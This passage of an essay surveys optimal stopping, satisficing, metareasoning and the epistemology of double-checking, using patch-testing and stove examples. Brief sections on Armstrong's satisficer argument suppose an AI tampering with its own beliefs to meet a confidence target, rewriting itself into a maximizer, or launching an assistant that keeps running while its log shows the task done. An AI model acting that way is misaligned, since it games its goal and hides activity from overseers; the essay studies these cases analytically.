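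Each failed test multiplies the odds of a fault by four, and each pass divides them by four. The best rule, found by working through the possible sequences of results, is to hand over the patch once passes outnumber failures by two, rewrite it once failures outnumber passes by two, and otherwise test again. The agent therefore hands over the patch when the probability of a fault falls to about 0.007 and rewrites it when the probability rises to 0.64. These limits are lopsided because handing over a faulty patch is a much worse mistake than rewriting a sound one. The expected loss, including the tests, is 5, half of what it was without testing.

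The reason there should be exactly two limits is less obvious. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* uses an argument close to Good's to rule out, for example, an agent that ought to stop at a belief of 0.02, continue at 0.01 and stop again at 0.005. The agent's loss is its cost beyond that of the right choice. The lowest loss it can expect, including the cost of tests, forms a curve over its possible beliefs. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two beliefs the agent starts with. If the agent sees the coin, its average loss can't be higher than if it started from the blend of the two beliefs, since it could always ignore the coin. The curve therefore never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points.

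The loss from stopping at once and handing over the patch is a straight line that starts at zero when the agent is certain the patch is sound. The curve also starts at zero there and can't rise above that line, because stopping at once is always an option. If stopping is best at a belief of 0.02, the curve meets the line there and must follow it back to zero, so stopping is also best at 0.01. The same reasoning applies at the other end, which leaves a single range of beliefs in the middle where testing may be worthwhile.

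How long the agent tests depends on the results. In 68 cases out of 100, the first two tests agree and it stops. In about one case in ten, it needs more than four tests. It uses the same rule every time, so a long record of tests may just mean that the results kept contradicting each other. When each test costs less, the limits at which the agent stops move further apart. But each result multiplies or divides the odds, so the average number of tests grows only about as fast as the logarithm of 1/cost.

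### Looking one check ahead

With clean tests, the agent could decide by valuing the next test alone. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule, under which the agent stops as soon as stopping now is at least as good as taking one more observation and then stopping. If an optimal rule exists, the agent is right to continue whenever the look-ahead rule favours it, because at least one plan beats stopping. But the look-ahead rule can make the agent stop too early.

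In the example of the unreliable tests, the agent runs one test and it fails, which raises the probability of a fault to 0.31. Rewriting is now the better choice. If a second test fails, rewriting is still better. If it passes, the probability returns to 0.1, where rewriting is as good as handing over. Neither result gives the agent a reason not to rewrite, so the second test has no value on its own. But the agent should still run it, because a pass might be followed by two more passes. The expected cost of continuing to test is 7.9, compared with 10 for rewriting at once.

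The same happens after an initial pass, so an agent that looks only one test ahead always stops after the first test. Its expected cost is 5.6 instead of 5. A check is worthless if no result could change what the agent does, including which further checks it runs.

In another common case, the agent has to prepare before it can check. Suppose writing a test costs 3 and reveals nothing, and running it costs 1 and is worth 7.2. An agent that looks only one step ahead would not write the test, and would miss a net gain of 3.2.

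Looking two steps ahead may not be enough either. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of someone estimating how often a rare event happens, starting from an expected rate of one in a hundred observations. One more observation isn't worth making, even with the option of a second, but it is worth making with the option of continuing to the forty-first. The first observation will almost certainly show no event. If it does show one, the rate becomes much more uncertain, and a long run of further observations is then worth making.

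Looking one step ahead gives the best policy when a problem is monotone, meaning that once the rule favours stopping, it would keep favouring it whatever the agent observed next. (If there is no limit on the number of observations, some technical conditions must also hold.) The problem with clean tests is monotone because each pass makes the next test worth less and a failure ends the run. With unreliable tests, a surprising result can make testing worthwhile again, so the problem isn't monotone.

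When the shortcut fails, the full calculation can be enormous. According to the chapter, allowing for 20 observations with ten possible values each already makes it too large for a computer, even ignoring the resources the agent would use to do the calculation.

Someone judging an agent from outside can use the one-line formula from the patch example to prove that the agent checked too little, but the formula alone can't prove that it checked too much. Stopping is a mistake if the next check, valued alone, is worth more than it costs, but continuing may still be part of the best policy when it isn't.

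### What the length of a check reveals

Two results about optimal stopping show that long checking doesn't necessarily mean that the problem is hard or that the agent doesn't know when to stop.

In Wald's problem, the agent knows how much is at stake and has to find out only which option is better. Suppose it is comparing two versions of a patch and knows that one of them will save the owner 50, but doesn't know which. If a hundred tests come out evenly balanced, the agent still has 50 at stake and as much reason to test further as when it began. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, instead assume that the agent doesn't know how much better the better option is. Evenly balanced evidence then suggests that the two versions are about equally good, so the amount of evidence the agent should need before choosing shrinks towards zero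 over time.

In their model, quick choices are more likely to be correct than slow ones, provided that the agent's initial beliefs are right. This fits many experiments in which people who take longer to choose are less likely to pick the option that is usually chosen. The agent deliberates longest in the close cases, where it would have chosen badly more often anyway, so the lower accuracy of slow choices doesn't show that the extra deliberation was useless or harmful.

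Fudenberg and colleagues also show that if the cost of time can vary freely as the agent goes on, any stopping boundary is optimal under some cost function. So without information about an agent's costs, a record of when it stopped can't show that it stopped at the wrong time. They add that the costs needed to justify a given pattern may or may not be plausible, so the pattern can still be criticized on that ground. Someone who defends running 500 tests on a one-line patch by supposing that each test costs less than the last has to explain why it would.

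The second result, from Gonçalves's *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024), is that as Wald's problem gets harder, accuracy falls steadily but the best expected stopping time first rises and then falls. A problem is harder here when the agent gets less information per unit of time. In an easy problem the agent soon knows the answer, and in a very hard one it would learn so slowly that finding out isn't worth the time.

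The patch example behaves in the same way. Go back to the tests that never fail a sound patch, keep the cost at 1, and vary the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity of each test | Tests worth running if all pass | Probability of an error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent in the fourth row is right to run four tests, and the agent in the last row is right to hand over its patch untested, even with a one-in-ten chance of an error. The former would seem fussy and the latter careless if they were judged only by the number of tests they ran.

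An agent with a fixed standard of confidence might instead insist on reducing the probability of an error to 0.0044, the level reached after two good tests. If the tests had a sensitivity of 0.1, it would need 31 of them, each worth less than it costs. Gonçalves notes that in standard models with a fixed threshold, harder problems always take longer, as if the agent couldn't tell which problems were hard. A number of checks that keeps rising as checks become less informative is therefore a better sign of a poor stopping rule than a high number on one task.

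Differences in skill make the record even harder to interpret. Gonçalves models a more able agent as one for which effort costs less, and finds that it always chooses better, but decides faster on simple problems and more slowly on complex ones. He observes that students who hand in an exam early tend to be either much better or much worse than the rest. Better sources of information have a similarly mixed effect. *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems* (Lehrer and Wang, 2023) shows that a more accurate source widens the range of cases in which an agent should wait for more information. In the table, a test with a sensitivity of 0.2 is worth running when one with a sensitivity of 0.1 isn't, but a perfect test would need to run only once.

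Gonçalves suggests changing the incentives instead of timing the agent. If one of two options pays an extra cent, people will choose it more often, especially in harder problems, where they are less sure which option is better. A similar experiment with checking would vary the loss from an undetected error and see whether the agent responds. The expected response is small, however, because the best number of tests grows with the logarithm of the stakes. In the patch example, where each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a cost of 1, increasing the saving per caught error from 90 to 900 raises the best number of tests only from two to three. An agent that barely reacts to a tenfold change in the stakes may therefore still be following the optimal rule.

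## The view that bounded agents should stop at good enough

To work out that two tests were enough, the agent with the patch needed to know the probability of an error, the sensitivity of the test and how bad each outcome would be. Real agents rarely have all these numbers, and often couldn't finish the calculation if they did. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that they instead examine their options one at a time and take the first that is good enough.

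### What the optimal rule requires

In the classical theory, an agent must know the possible outcomes of each action, attach probabilities to them and rank them all consistently. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. A satisficer only has to tell satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones.

Looking for a good move instead of the best one saves a chess player a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves of a middle game, eight by each player. When he looked only for a good move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another.

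His other example is a house seller who has to accept or reject each day's offers before seeing the next day's. The best price to hold out for today is the price the seller could expect to get by waiting and setting every later price optimally. But to calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to offers until an acceptable one comes in. Simon suggests that the standard generally rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

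Simon accepts that a seller who knew the cost of waiting could weigh it against the likely gain and work out the optimal time to hold out. But he argues that agents generally don't know such costs.

In a second paper, from 1956, Simon considered how little calculation an organism needs to survive. He recalls in his autobiography, quoted in the blog post *Simon’s Models of My Life*, that relatively simple choice mechanisms were enough in an uncertain environment, even for an organism with several needs that could not be measured on a common scale. He adds that natural selection requires survivors only to be fitter than their losing competitors. But an owner who wants working patches needs more than a rule that is good enough for survival, and would want to know how much worse such a rule does than the optimal one.

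### When a fixed standard is optimal

Stopping at good enough sometimes does no worse than maximizing. With the clean tests, another test is worth running only if 0.8 × 90 × the probability of an error is more than 1, so the agent should stop once that probability is below 1/72, or about 0.014. An agent that knew this threshold but not how it was derived would stop exactly where a maximizer does. Wald's two limits are also standards of this sort.

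Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, prove a similar result for an agent that examines options one at a time, pays the same cost for each, and can always go back to the best one so far. If the values of the options are independent draws from a known distribution, the agent should stop at the first option worth at least u, where

expected value of max(z − u, 0) = cost of evaluating one option

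and z is the value of the next option. The left-hand side is the average improvement the next option would bring to an agent that already has u. The standard doesn't depend on how many options remain, because the agent faces the same comparison after each one.

The researchers tested this on students at New York University. Each student chose from 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum was written out in words as three or seven additions and subtractions. The values averaged about $4, and large ones were rare. If evaluating an option cost a student the equivalent of 25 cents, then according to the formula the student should stop after finding a sum of about $11 or more.

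In the basic experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. In another version, with 76 students, the computer picked a random moment within two minutes and recorded whichever option the student had selected then. This gave students a reason to keep their best option so far selected, which let the researchers see what each student already had when they went on searching.

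Most students switched from worse options to better ones, as they would if they evaluated options one by one. The rule that students stop once an option meets a fixed standard correctly described whether they stopped or continued in about 86 percent of cases with simple sums and 78 percent with complicated ones, compared with 50 percent for random stopping. A fixed time limit fitted poorly, because students who found a valuable option right away stopped quickly. Caplin and colleagues also tested whether students looked at every option but miscalculated, but this predicted smaller losses than the students suffered.

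The estimated standards for the students without a time limit, in dollars, were:

| Number of options | Simple sums | Complicated sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 8.41 |
| 20 | 11.73 | 8.39 |
| 40 | 16.38 | 10.39 |

The students settled for less when the sums were harder, as the optimal rule prescribes. But they also held out for more when there were more options, which the rule does not prescribe. If they cared only about expected dollars, stopping at $10.05 implies evaluating a simple sum cost them about 32 cents, and stopping at $16.38 implies it cost about 6 cents, even though the sums were equally hard.

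The researchers also found little sign that the students lowered their standards in the version with random recording, where the optimal standard fell over time because later selections were less likely to count. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking through a larger set teaches you more about what is available. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), who tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, likewise found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

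### Thinking as an action with a price

Some checks, such as redoing a calculation, don't collect any new evidence from the world. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from them, but a bounded agent can, because it can't see everything that follows from what it knows. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which raises the question of how much deliberation is appropriate.

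Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an answer in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and in their account a computation is an action like any other, with a cost and an expected benefit:

value of a computation = expected utility of the action chosen after it − expected utility of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the time it takes

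Suppose the agent is choosing between two ways to repair a patch, which it estimates to be worth 10 and 9. Thinking further about the second would reduce the payoff by 0.2. The extra thinking has a one-in-four chance of raising that repair's estimate to 12, and would otherwise lower it to 8. The agent would switch to the second repair only if the estimate rose, for a gain of 2. The expected gain from thinking further is therefore 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting the 0.2.

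Nicholas Hay, Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony developed a fuller theory in *Selecting Computations* (2012). They treat each computation, such as a simulated game of Go, as a noisy sample of how good an option is. At every point the agent either takes another sample or chooses the option that currently looks best. On average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. They also show by counterexample that an optimal policy may never reach a decision. With the unreliable tests of the patch, for example, the agent would be right to keep testing forever if passes and failures kept alternating, though the probability of such a run is zero.

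### Deciding how long to decide

Metareasoning also uses resources. Suppose that working out whether to run the next clean test costs 0.5, half as much as the test. The two-test plan saves 6.72 on average before deliberation is counted. If the agent deliberates before each test, including the third one that it decides against, deliberation costs about 1.4 on average and reduces the saving to 5.3. An agent that always runs exactly one test, without deliberating, saves 6.2.

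An agent could calculate whether deliberating is worthwhile before it deliberates. But that calculation also takes time, so the agent could first calculate whether the calculation is worth doing, and so on without end. An agent that had to justify every step this way could never start.

One solution is to give the agent a policy in advance. A designer might work out the two-test plan once and build it in, and training can similarly give a language model a policy for when to stop. The designer still has to decide how long to spend on the calculation, but can spread that effort over many uses. If the calculation takes 1,000 units of effort and the agent handles 10,000 patches, it adds only 0.1 units per patch.

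An agent also doesn't need to calculate its stopping policy. In *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, Jehiel and Steiner (2019) suggest that an agent might acquire a good stopping rule through trial and error or evolution, though an evolved rule may not suit each particular problem. The students' habit of holding out for more in larger sets may be an example of such a mismatch. Simon allowed for several levels of rationality, since the process that adjusts an agent's standard can itself be more or less rational, and he asked only that theorists make clear which level they mean.

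The other answer is to use an estimate so simple that it takes almost no computation. Russell and Wefald do this by looking one step ahead, valuing a computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. As with the unreliable tests, this can make the agent stop too soon. The agent also has to use the estimate without checking whether it is worth making. Both answers end the regress by having the agent follow a rule it hasn't evaluated. The rule may still be a good one, and someone else can compare its results with those of other rules.

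### How hard it is to find the best tests

Finding the best policy in advance can be impractical even for a designer with plenty of time. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (Soloviev and Halpern, 2022) studies an agent that has to judge whether a compound statement is true after a limited number of noisy tests of its parts. For example, a quality assurance team may have to certify a memory stick that works only if its controller chip works and not too many of its memory cells have failed. The agent is rewarded for a correct guess, penalized for a wrong one, and can decline to guess.

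You can find the best strategy by working backwards through every possible sequence of tests and results, but with ten parts and 20 tests, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ endpoints to consider. Probably no method is fast in every case. Even if the tests are perfect and a wrong guess is infinitely bad, finding out whether any strategy has a positive expected payoff is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as many problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

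The best choice of tests can be surprising even in small cases. Suppose an agent has to judge whether at least one of two components works. Each has an even chance of working, each test gives the right answer three times out of four, and the agent can run two tests. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 16. The agent does better to test one component twice, though testing each once seems more natural. If both tests of the same component come back positive, the chance that neither component works is 1/20, so guessing that at least one works has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. If the agent tests each component once and gets two positives, the chance that neither works is 1/16, and the same guess has an expected payoff of 15/16 − 1 = −1/16.

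The best strategy is therefore to test one component twice and ignore the other. This might look careless to someone who didn't know the payoffs, because the two components are equally important. The second test is informative because its errors are independent of the first test's.

Soloviev and Halpern suggest choosing each test at random and then either making the best guess or not guessing, whichever looks better. If any strategy has a positive expected payoff, this one does too, because it will sometimes choose the same informative sequence of tests and can decline to guess otherwise. In the example, it picks the same component twice half the time, so it earns half of what the best strategy does. In general, the guarantee is only that the agent does better than it would by never guessing. That might be enough for a satisficer, but it doesn't specify how much less the agent earns than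 it would with the best strategy.

### Running the same procedure again

An agent's memory can be as limited as its computing power. Jehiel and Steiner consider an agent that can collect as many signals as it likes but remembers only the latest one when it acts. They ask whether it should act on its first signal or "hesitate" by running the same procedure again after some results but not others.

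In their example, the agent decides whether to make an investment that earns 1 in a good economy and loses 2 in a bad one. The two are equally likely, and each signal is right nine times out of ten. After a good signal, investing has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the agent instead forgets that signal, draws another and acts on the new one alone, it has a 0.81 chance of investing in a good economy and a 0.01 chance of investing in a bad one, for an expected payoff of 0.81 − 0.02 = 0.79. After a bad signal, drawing again would leave it worse off.

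But the agent shouldn't draw again after every good signal, because then it would never invest. The best policy is to draw again after a good signal about 35 percent of the time, which raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.35 to about 0.36. Under this policy, an agent that is about to act gains nothing on average by starting the process over. Jehiel and Steiner prove that this holds for every optimal policy in their model, and that some hesitation is typically optimal.

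The gain in this example is small, and the basic model ignores losses from delay. If each signal reduced the payoff by more than 0.09, the agent should act on the first one. A little more memory would also help more than hesitation. An agent that could remember two signals and invested only when both were good would have an expected payoff of 0.395 before any deduction for the signals.

Even so, repetition that looks wasteful can be rational for an agent with a poor memory. If the agent can't recall earlier results, and handing over a bad patch is worse than rewriting a good one, running a test again after a pass may be its best protection, though the rerun may puzzle someone who can see every earlier result in the log. The agent may also have reason to rerun a failed test. In the model, an agent with a strong prior belief tends to discard results that contradict that belief and draw again,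 which looks like confirmation bias.

This defence of repetition applies only if the procedure can give a different result the second time and the agent repeats it more often after some results than after others. If the agent reran the test with the same probability whatever the result, it would end up with each result exactly as often as if it had stopped after the first run. An agent that can read its own log can do better by combining the results. Real deliberators may fall somewhere between simply repeating the procedure and combining its results. In a 2018 version of the paper, Jehiel and Steiner cite brain recordings of rats and monkeys in which the animals seem to alternate between their options before choosing. The monkey study suggests that monkeys carry information over from one round to the next.

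### Stopping at a set probability

A designer who can't calculate the best amount of checking could tell the agent to stop once its probability of success passes a set threshold. Suppose a paperclip machine is told to stop when it is 99 percent sure it has made 32 paperclips. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the worry that the machine can never be certain that it is 99 percent sure. It might then have to check its own confidence, check that check, and so on without ever stopping.

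The post answers that the machine only has to be 99 percent sure, and doesn't have to know that it is. If it is programmed to halt when the probability exceeds 0.99, it halts when it reaches that state. A thermostat likewise turns off the heating at 20 degrees without first checking that it has read the temperature correctly.

But this works only if the limit is part of the program that runs the machine. If the machine's goal is to be 99 percent sure, it has a reason to care about its own beliefs. A commenter points out that this could conflict with its need for accurate beliefs, and that the machine might become 99 percent sure by tampering with its beliefs instead of making paperclips.

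The checks also have to be able to reach p. In the earlier example of faulty vision, recounting could never reduce the machine's doubt below 0.0001. If it had to be 99.995 percent sure and could only recount, it would never stop, even though it was a satisficer. Simon's falling standard would eventually let it stop. Like any confidence threshold, a fixed p also doesn't account for the stakes. With the clean tests, the right stopping point falls from a 0.014 probability of error to 0.0014 if catching an error saves 900 instead of 90.

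### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Stuart Armstrong questions whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep such a limit. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he considers a satisficer that can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and the level is 9, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. A maximizer with the same utility function always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so on average it does at least as well as the satisficer. If reaching the set level is complicated and self-modification is easy, the satisficer's simplest plan may be to turn itself into a maximizer.

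A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by maximizing. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins, she is offered 9 but can turn that down for 10. Accepting the 9, as a satisficer would, gives her an expected 8.5 before the toss, while holding out for 10 gives her the 9 she wants. An agent that stops testing at the first acceptable result can miss an average target in the same way, because it doesn't do well enough on easy tasks to make up for what it loses on hard ones.

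Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong accepts this, but notes that she would then already be behaving as a maximizer. The objection is weaker when the agent can reach its target without rewriting itself. Becoming a maximizer is then only one of its acceptable options, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it chooses.

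Another reply is to put the limit into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong answers that this agent is already a maximizer and would obsessively count its paperclips, like the agent in Bostrom's footnote. His own satisficer avoids this because being 90 percent sure of ten paperclips is enough for it. A later work, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, describes algorithms that aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. Such an agent would have no obvious reason to become a maximizer of the variable, since overshooting would also miss the target.

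In this comparison, Armstrong also assumes that the maximizer can find the best option without using any resources on the search. This may be false for a bounded agent. In the example above, the agent that deliberated before every test did worse than the one that always ran a single test. A maximizer that accounted for the resources its own thinking uses would also adopt the simple rule, and might then check no more than a satisficer does.

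A satisficer could also cause trouble without changing itself. Another commenter on the post points out that an easy way to meet a target is often to build a maximizing assistant to gather resources, and that the assistant may keep working after the target is met. The satisficer's own log would then end at an acceptable result even though the assistant was still running.

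## The view that knowledge, not cost, settles when to stop

A maximizer stops checking because of the resources the next check would use, and a satisficer stops because it has met a set standard. Some philosophers think that knowledge can also be a reason to stop. On this view, if you know that the stove is off, you shouldn't be investigating whether it is, however little effort another look would take.

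Friedman's *Checking Again* (2019) describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast, gets ready for work, and looks at the dial before leaving. The dial is off. Outside, she wonders whether she read it correctly and goes back to look again. Then she thinks the dial might be broken, so she feels the burner, which is cold. Worried that her hand wasn't close enough, she asks a neighbour to check, and when she starts to doubt the neighbour, she asks a friend.

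She is clearly wasting time and energy, but Friedman wants to know whether she is also going wrong as an inquirer. It is hard to see how she could be, because each new check gives her more evidence that the stove is off. By Good's theorem, free evidence never makes a choice worse on average, and some philosophers have argued that it doesn't make beliefs less accurate on average either. Nor can rechecking always be a fault. Even if your doctors know which arm they have to amputate, you would want them to look at your chart again first. (Friedman leaves aside the compulsive checking that belongs to a disorder.)

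### When the evidence is too good

On Friedman's account, you can only recheck something you already have a view about, and you have to be trying to find something out, so jiggling a lock out of habit doesn't count. She argues that you can't inquire into a question without suspending judgment about it. It would make little sense, for example, to claim to know who won an election but be curious about who won it. The person rechecking the stove therefore believes that it is off, suspends judgment, looks, and believes again that it is off.

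Suspending judgment can be unreasonable, just as believing can. If you have just been talking to Joe at a party, it is unreasonable to suspend judgment about whether he is there. Friedman calls evidence this good "suspension-proof". Repeated checks eventually make the evidence about the stove that good too. After that, checking again means suspending judgment when the evidence doesn't justify it, even if the person would still learn something and knows it.

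This argument doesn't mention cost, so it applies even to a free check, which the value-of-information standard never counts against an agent. But Friedman says only that there is a serious consideration against checking again, and isn't sure that doing so is strictly impermissible. She sets no number of checks, and allows that the stopping point may vary with the stakes. Learning more by accident is also fine, for example if the building's superintendent calls and mentions that the stove is off.

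The argument also requires the inquirer to suspend judgment. Friedman considers saying instead that the person with the stove loses confidence, and expects a similar argument to work. But an agent that reasons with probabilities can run a free test without first losing any confidence, and it never holds an attitude that its evidence doesn't support.

### The case against inquiring into what you know

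Friedman accepts that people who know an address or a recipe may double-check it, as long as they suspend judgment while they do. Under the ignorance norm, you shouldn't inquire into a question while you know its answer. Willard-Kyle writes in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry* that a growing number of epistemologists endorse this norm. In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard quotes several similar statements, including Dennis Whitcomb's comparison of inquiring when you already know the answer to eating when you are already nourished.

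Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, sets out the best argument for the norm before rejecting its conclusion. The argument starts from the premise that if you know something, you can use it as a starting point in further inquiry. So if you know that the stove is off and then ask whether it is off, you can reason "it is off, therefore it is off" and stop there. On this argument, inquiring any longer is a mistake.

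Decision theory gives the same result for an agent that treats whatever it knows as certain. Such an agent assigns zero probability to error, so checking has no value for it. The two approaches differ only if you can know something and still think you might be wrong. Woodard notes that most epistemologists believe you can, since otherwise we would know very little.

### Reasons to check it anyway

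Woodard argues that you can rationally double-check something you already know, because there are better states than merely knowing. In her examples, Deming knows that she locked her door but goes back to try it, to be certain. Riley solves an equation in an exam and substitutes the answer back in to become more confident. Sam remembers packing hot sauce on Monday and is 90 percent sure that he did, which Woodard counts as knowledge. He looks in his bag on Thursday to make his belief more resilient, meaning less likely to give way to new evidence before he travels on Saturday.

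Another of her characters, Carla, belongs to a team that knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain structures. The team looks for them again with an electron microscope, which relies on different physical processes. This makes its belief more sensitive to error, so the team would be more likely to notice if the belief were wrong. A check with high sensitivity helps make a belief sensitive in this way.

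A defender of the norm might say that Deming stops knowing the door is locked while she checks it. Woodard answers with two students who both know their exam answers. Only the better prepared one has time to check hers, and it would be odd if checking made her the one who lacked knowledge. A defender might also say that Deming is really asking whether she knows the door is locked. That seems less plausible for Riley, who is asking only whether the answer is right.

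These replies make a good case that checking what you know is sometimes rational. They don't establish when to stop, because almost any check could make you slightly more confident. Woodard accepts that checking again eventually becomes irrational, but here she argues only that checking is permissible.

Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees that it can be permissible to double-check what one already knows, but denies that double-checkers need a goal beyond knowledge. Beth knocks on her roommate Ann's door at seven to wake her for an interview, unaware that Ann woke up two minutes earlier. Beth's aim of getting Ann up has already been met, but it is still rational for her to pursue it. In the same way, a surgeon who knows she has to remove the left kidney, but isn't sure that she knows, can reread the file to make sure that she knows.

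Haziza's account explains what double-checkers want, but not how much of it is worth having. In another of the paper's examples, pressing the button on a car key locks the car 99.9 percent of the time, and it may be rational to press three times. The second press lowers the chance that the car is unlocked from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the third to one in a billion. A fourth would lower it further, so wanting to be sure doesn't explain why anyone would stop at three.

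Weatherson tries to explain what is wrong with reasoning "it is off, therefore it is off". He agrees that you can use whatever you know, but thinks you sometimes have a reason not to. In one example, Florian weighs his coffee beans on his best scale, then wonders whether the scale still works. He can't test it by comparing its reading of 24 grams with his knowledge that he has 24 grams of beans, because that knowledge came from the scale. He has to use another scale, even if it is less accurate, because setting aside what he knows gives him a more independent check. Weatherson adds that a simple rule, such as always trying the door after locking it, may work better than deciding each time whether to check.

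He also discusses a case from the philosopher Jessica Brown. A surgeon who knows which kidney to remove reads the notes before operating, and a nurse explains how terrible a mistake would be. Now suppose the surgeon has reread the notes every minute and is on her seventeenth reading. The nurse's explanation is still true, but it no longer justifies the rereading. Weatherson says that the first reading guards against having misremembered the morning's meeting, and that guarding against having misread the notes 16 times isn't worthwhile. The value of information explains why, since the stakes haven't changed but the chance that another reading would reveal an error has almost disappeared.

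In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira defends a duty to check in some cases. In one example, Andrea adds up her restaurant bill in her head and gets $45, then learns from a trustworthy source that she has taken a pill that probably makes her arithmetic unreliable. Palmira argues that she ought to double-check, for example with a calculator. If she had already used a calculator and asked the manager, learning about a pill that affects only mental arithmetic wouldn't give her this duty.

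So far this fits the cost standard, since the news raises the probability of an error and earlier independent checks lower it. But the duty Palmira describes applies even if nothing depends on the bill. If Andrea is late to meet a friend at the airport, she should leave at once. Palmira would say that Andrea still has the epistemic duty, but that a practical consideration outweighs it.

### A trivial loss and a grave one

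Suppose the stove is off and you are 99 percent sure of it. You lose 1 unit of value each time you check, and nothing by turning the stove off. Each check has a sensitivity of 0.8 and is independent of the others. If you leave for work with the stove on, a safety device will cut the gas and you will lose 5 units. A check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.04 units, which is less than the 1 unit you lose by checking, so you should leave for work.

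Without the safety device, leaving the stove on would cause a fire and a loss of 10,000. The first check is then worth 80. If all earlier checks come back clean, the second is worth 16, the third 3.2 and the fourth 0.65. It is therefore worth looking at the dial, feeling the burner and calling the neighbour, but not calling the friend.

Your evidence is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on evidence has to treat them alike:

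| Standard | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the next check costs more than it is worth | Don't check | Check up to three times |
| Don't inquire into what you know, if 99 percent is always enough for knowledge | Don't check | Don't check |
| Stop when the evidence is too good for suspending judgment | Checking may be fine at first | The same, though the stopping point may come later |
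| Check to gain certainty or resilience | You may check | You may check |
| Check to make sure that you know | You may check if you aren't sure that you know | The same |
| Check if you have evidence that your reasoning is faulty | No duty to check | No duty to check |
| Don't inquire into what you know, if knowledge depends on the stakes | Don't check | You don't know yet, so you should check |

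If the threshold for knowledge is fixed, the ignorance norm is terrible advice in the fire case. Its defenders can say that checking would be only an epistemic fault, and that practical considerations override it. But then costs, rather than the norm, determine when you should stop. Woodard sketches, but doesn't endorse, a view on which high stakes could require you to check what you know. *Valuable ignorance* argues that no single epistemic standard marks when we should close an inquiry.

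The view in the last row of the table comes closest to the cost standard. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, whose view Woodard discusses, hold that you know something only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true. If the stove is off, acting on that means leaving. With 5 at stake, you should leave without checking, so you can know that the stove is off. With 10,000 at stake, you should check first, so you don't know it, even though your evidence is just as good. After three clean checks you should leave, so you can know it again.

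On this view, knowledge can settle when to stop checking only because costs have already helped to determine what you know. This applies even when the stakes are low. In Woodard's example, LeBron believes that his train leaves from platform A. Catching the wrong train would be a minor inconvenience, but checking would be a smaller one, so he doesn't know that his train leaves from there. By the same reasoning, you wouldn't know that the stove with the safety device was off if a check cost 0.01 instead of 1. Some critics object that this makes knowledge too unstable.

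Weatherson defends a version of this view, though he doesn't think that people should always maximize expected utility, so his verdicts needn't exactly match an expected-utility calculation. He imagines two people who act on a belief that could harm others if it were false. One has no time to check it because she is helping with a rescue, and the other would rather look at social media. On his theory, only the first has knowledge, because the two differ in what they would give up by checking. He also denies knowledge to someone who skips an easy check because the possible catastrophe would harm only people she doesn't care about. Losses to other people therefore count on his theory, as they do in the task owner's benchmark, though they may not count in the agent's own.

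### Whether certainty is worth anything in itself

Under the cost standard, a check is worthless if no result could change what anyone does. The resilience and certainty that Woodard describes often have value under this standard because they affect later decisions. Sam looks in his bag on Thursday so that he won't feel the need to look again later. Carla's second experiment can help other scientists decide what to rely on. A calculation of a check's value counts these benefits as long as it covers later decisions and not only the next one.

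A better test is a check that can't affect any later outcome. Suppose Riley hands in the exam and then solves the equation again at home, when the mark can't change and Riley has no further use for the answer. On Woodard's account, Riley still gains something by becoming more confident, and wanting that doesn't seem irrational. If certainty is worth having for its own sake, a calculation based only on losses and repairs undervalues this check.

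Giving certainty a value of its own doesn't have to lead to endless checking. In the stove case with a loss of 5, suppose you value each percentage point of doubt removed at 2. The first check removes 0.8 of a point on average, which raises its value from 0.04 to 1.64, so it is worth making. A second check would be worth only 0.33, so it is not. Valuing certainty at this rate has the same effect as raising the loss from 5 to 205.

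## Whether reasoning models recheck their reasoning too much

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), which the model's owner pays for. The trace includes the model's rechecks, so researchers can count them, remove them and see whether the answers change.

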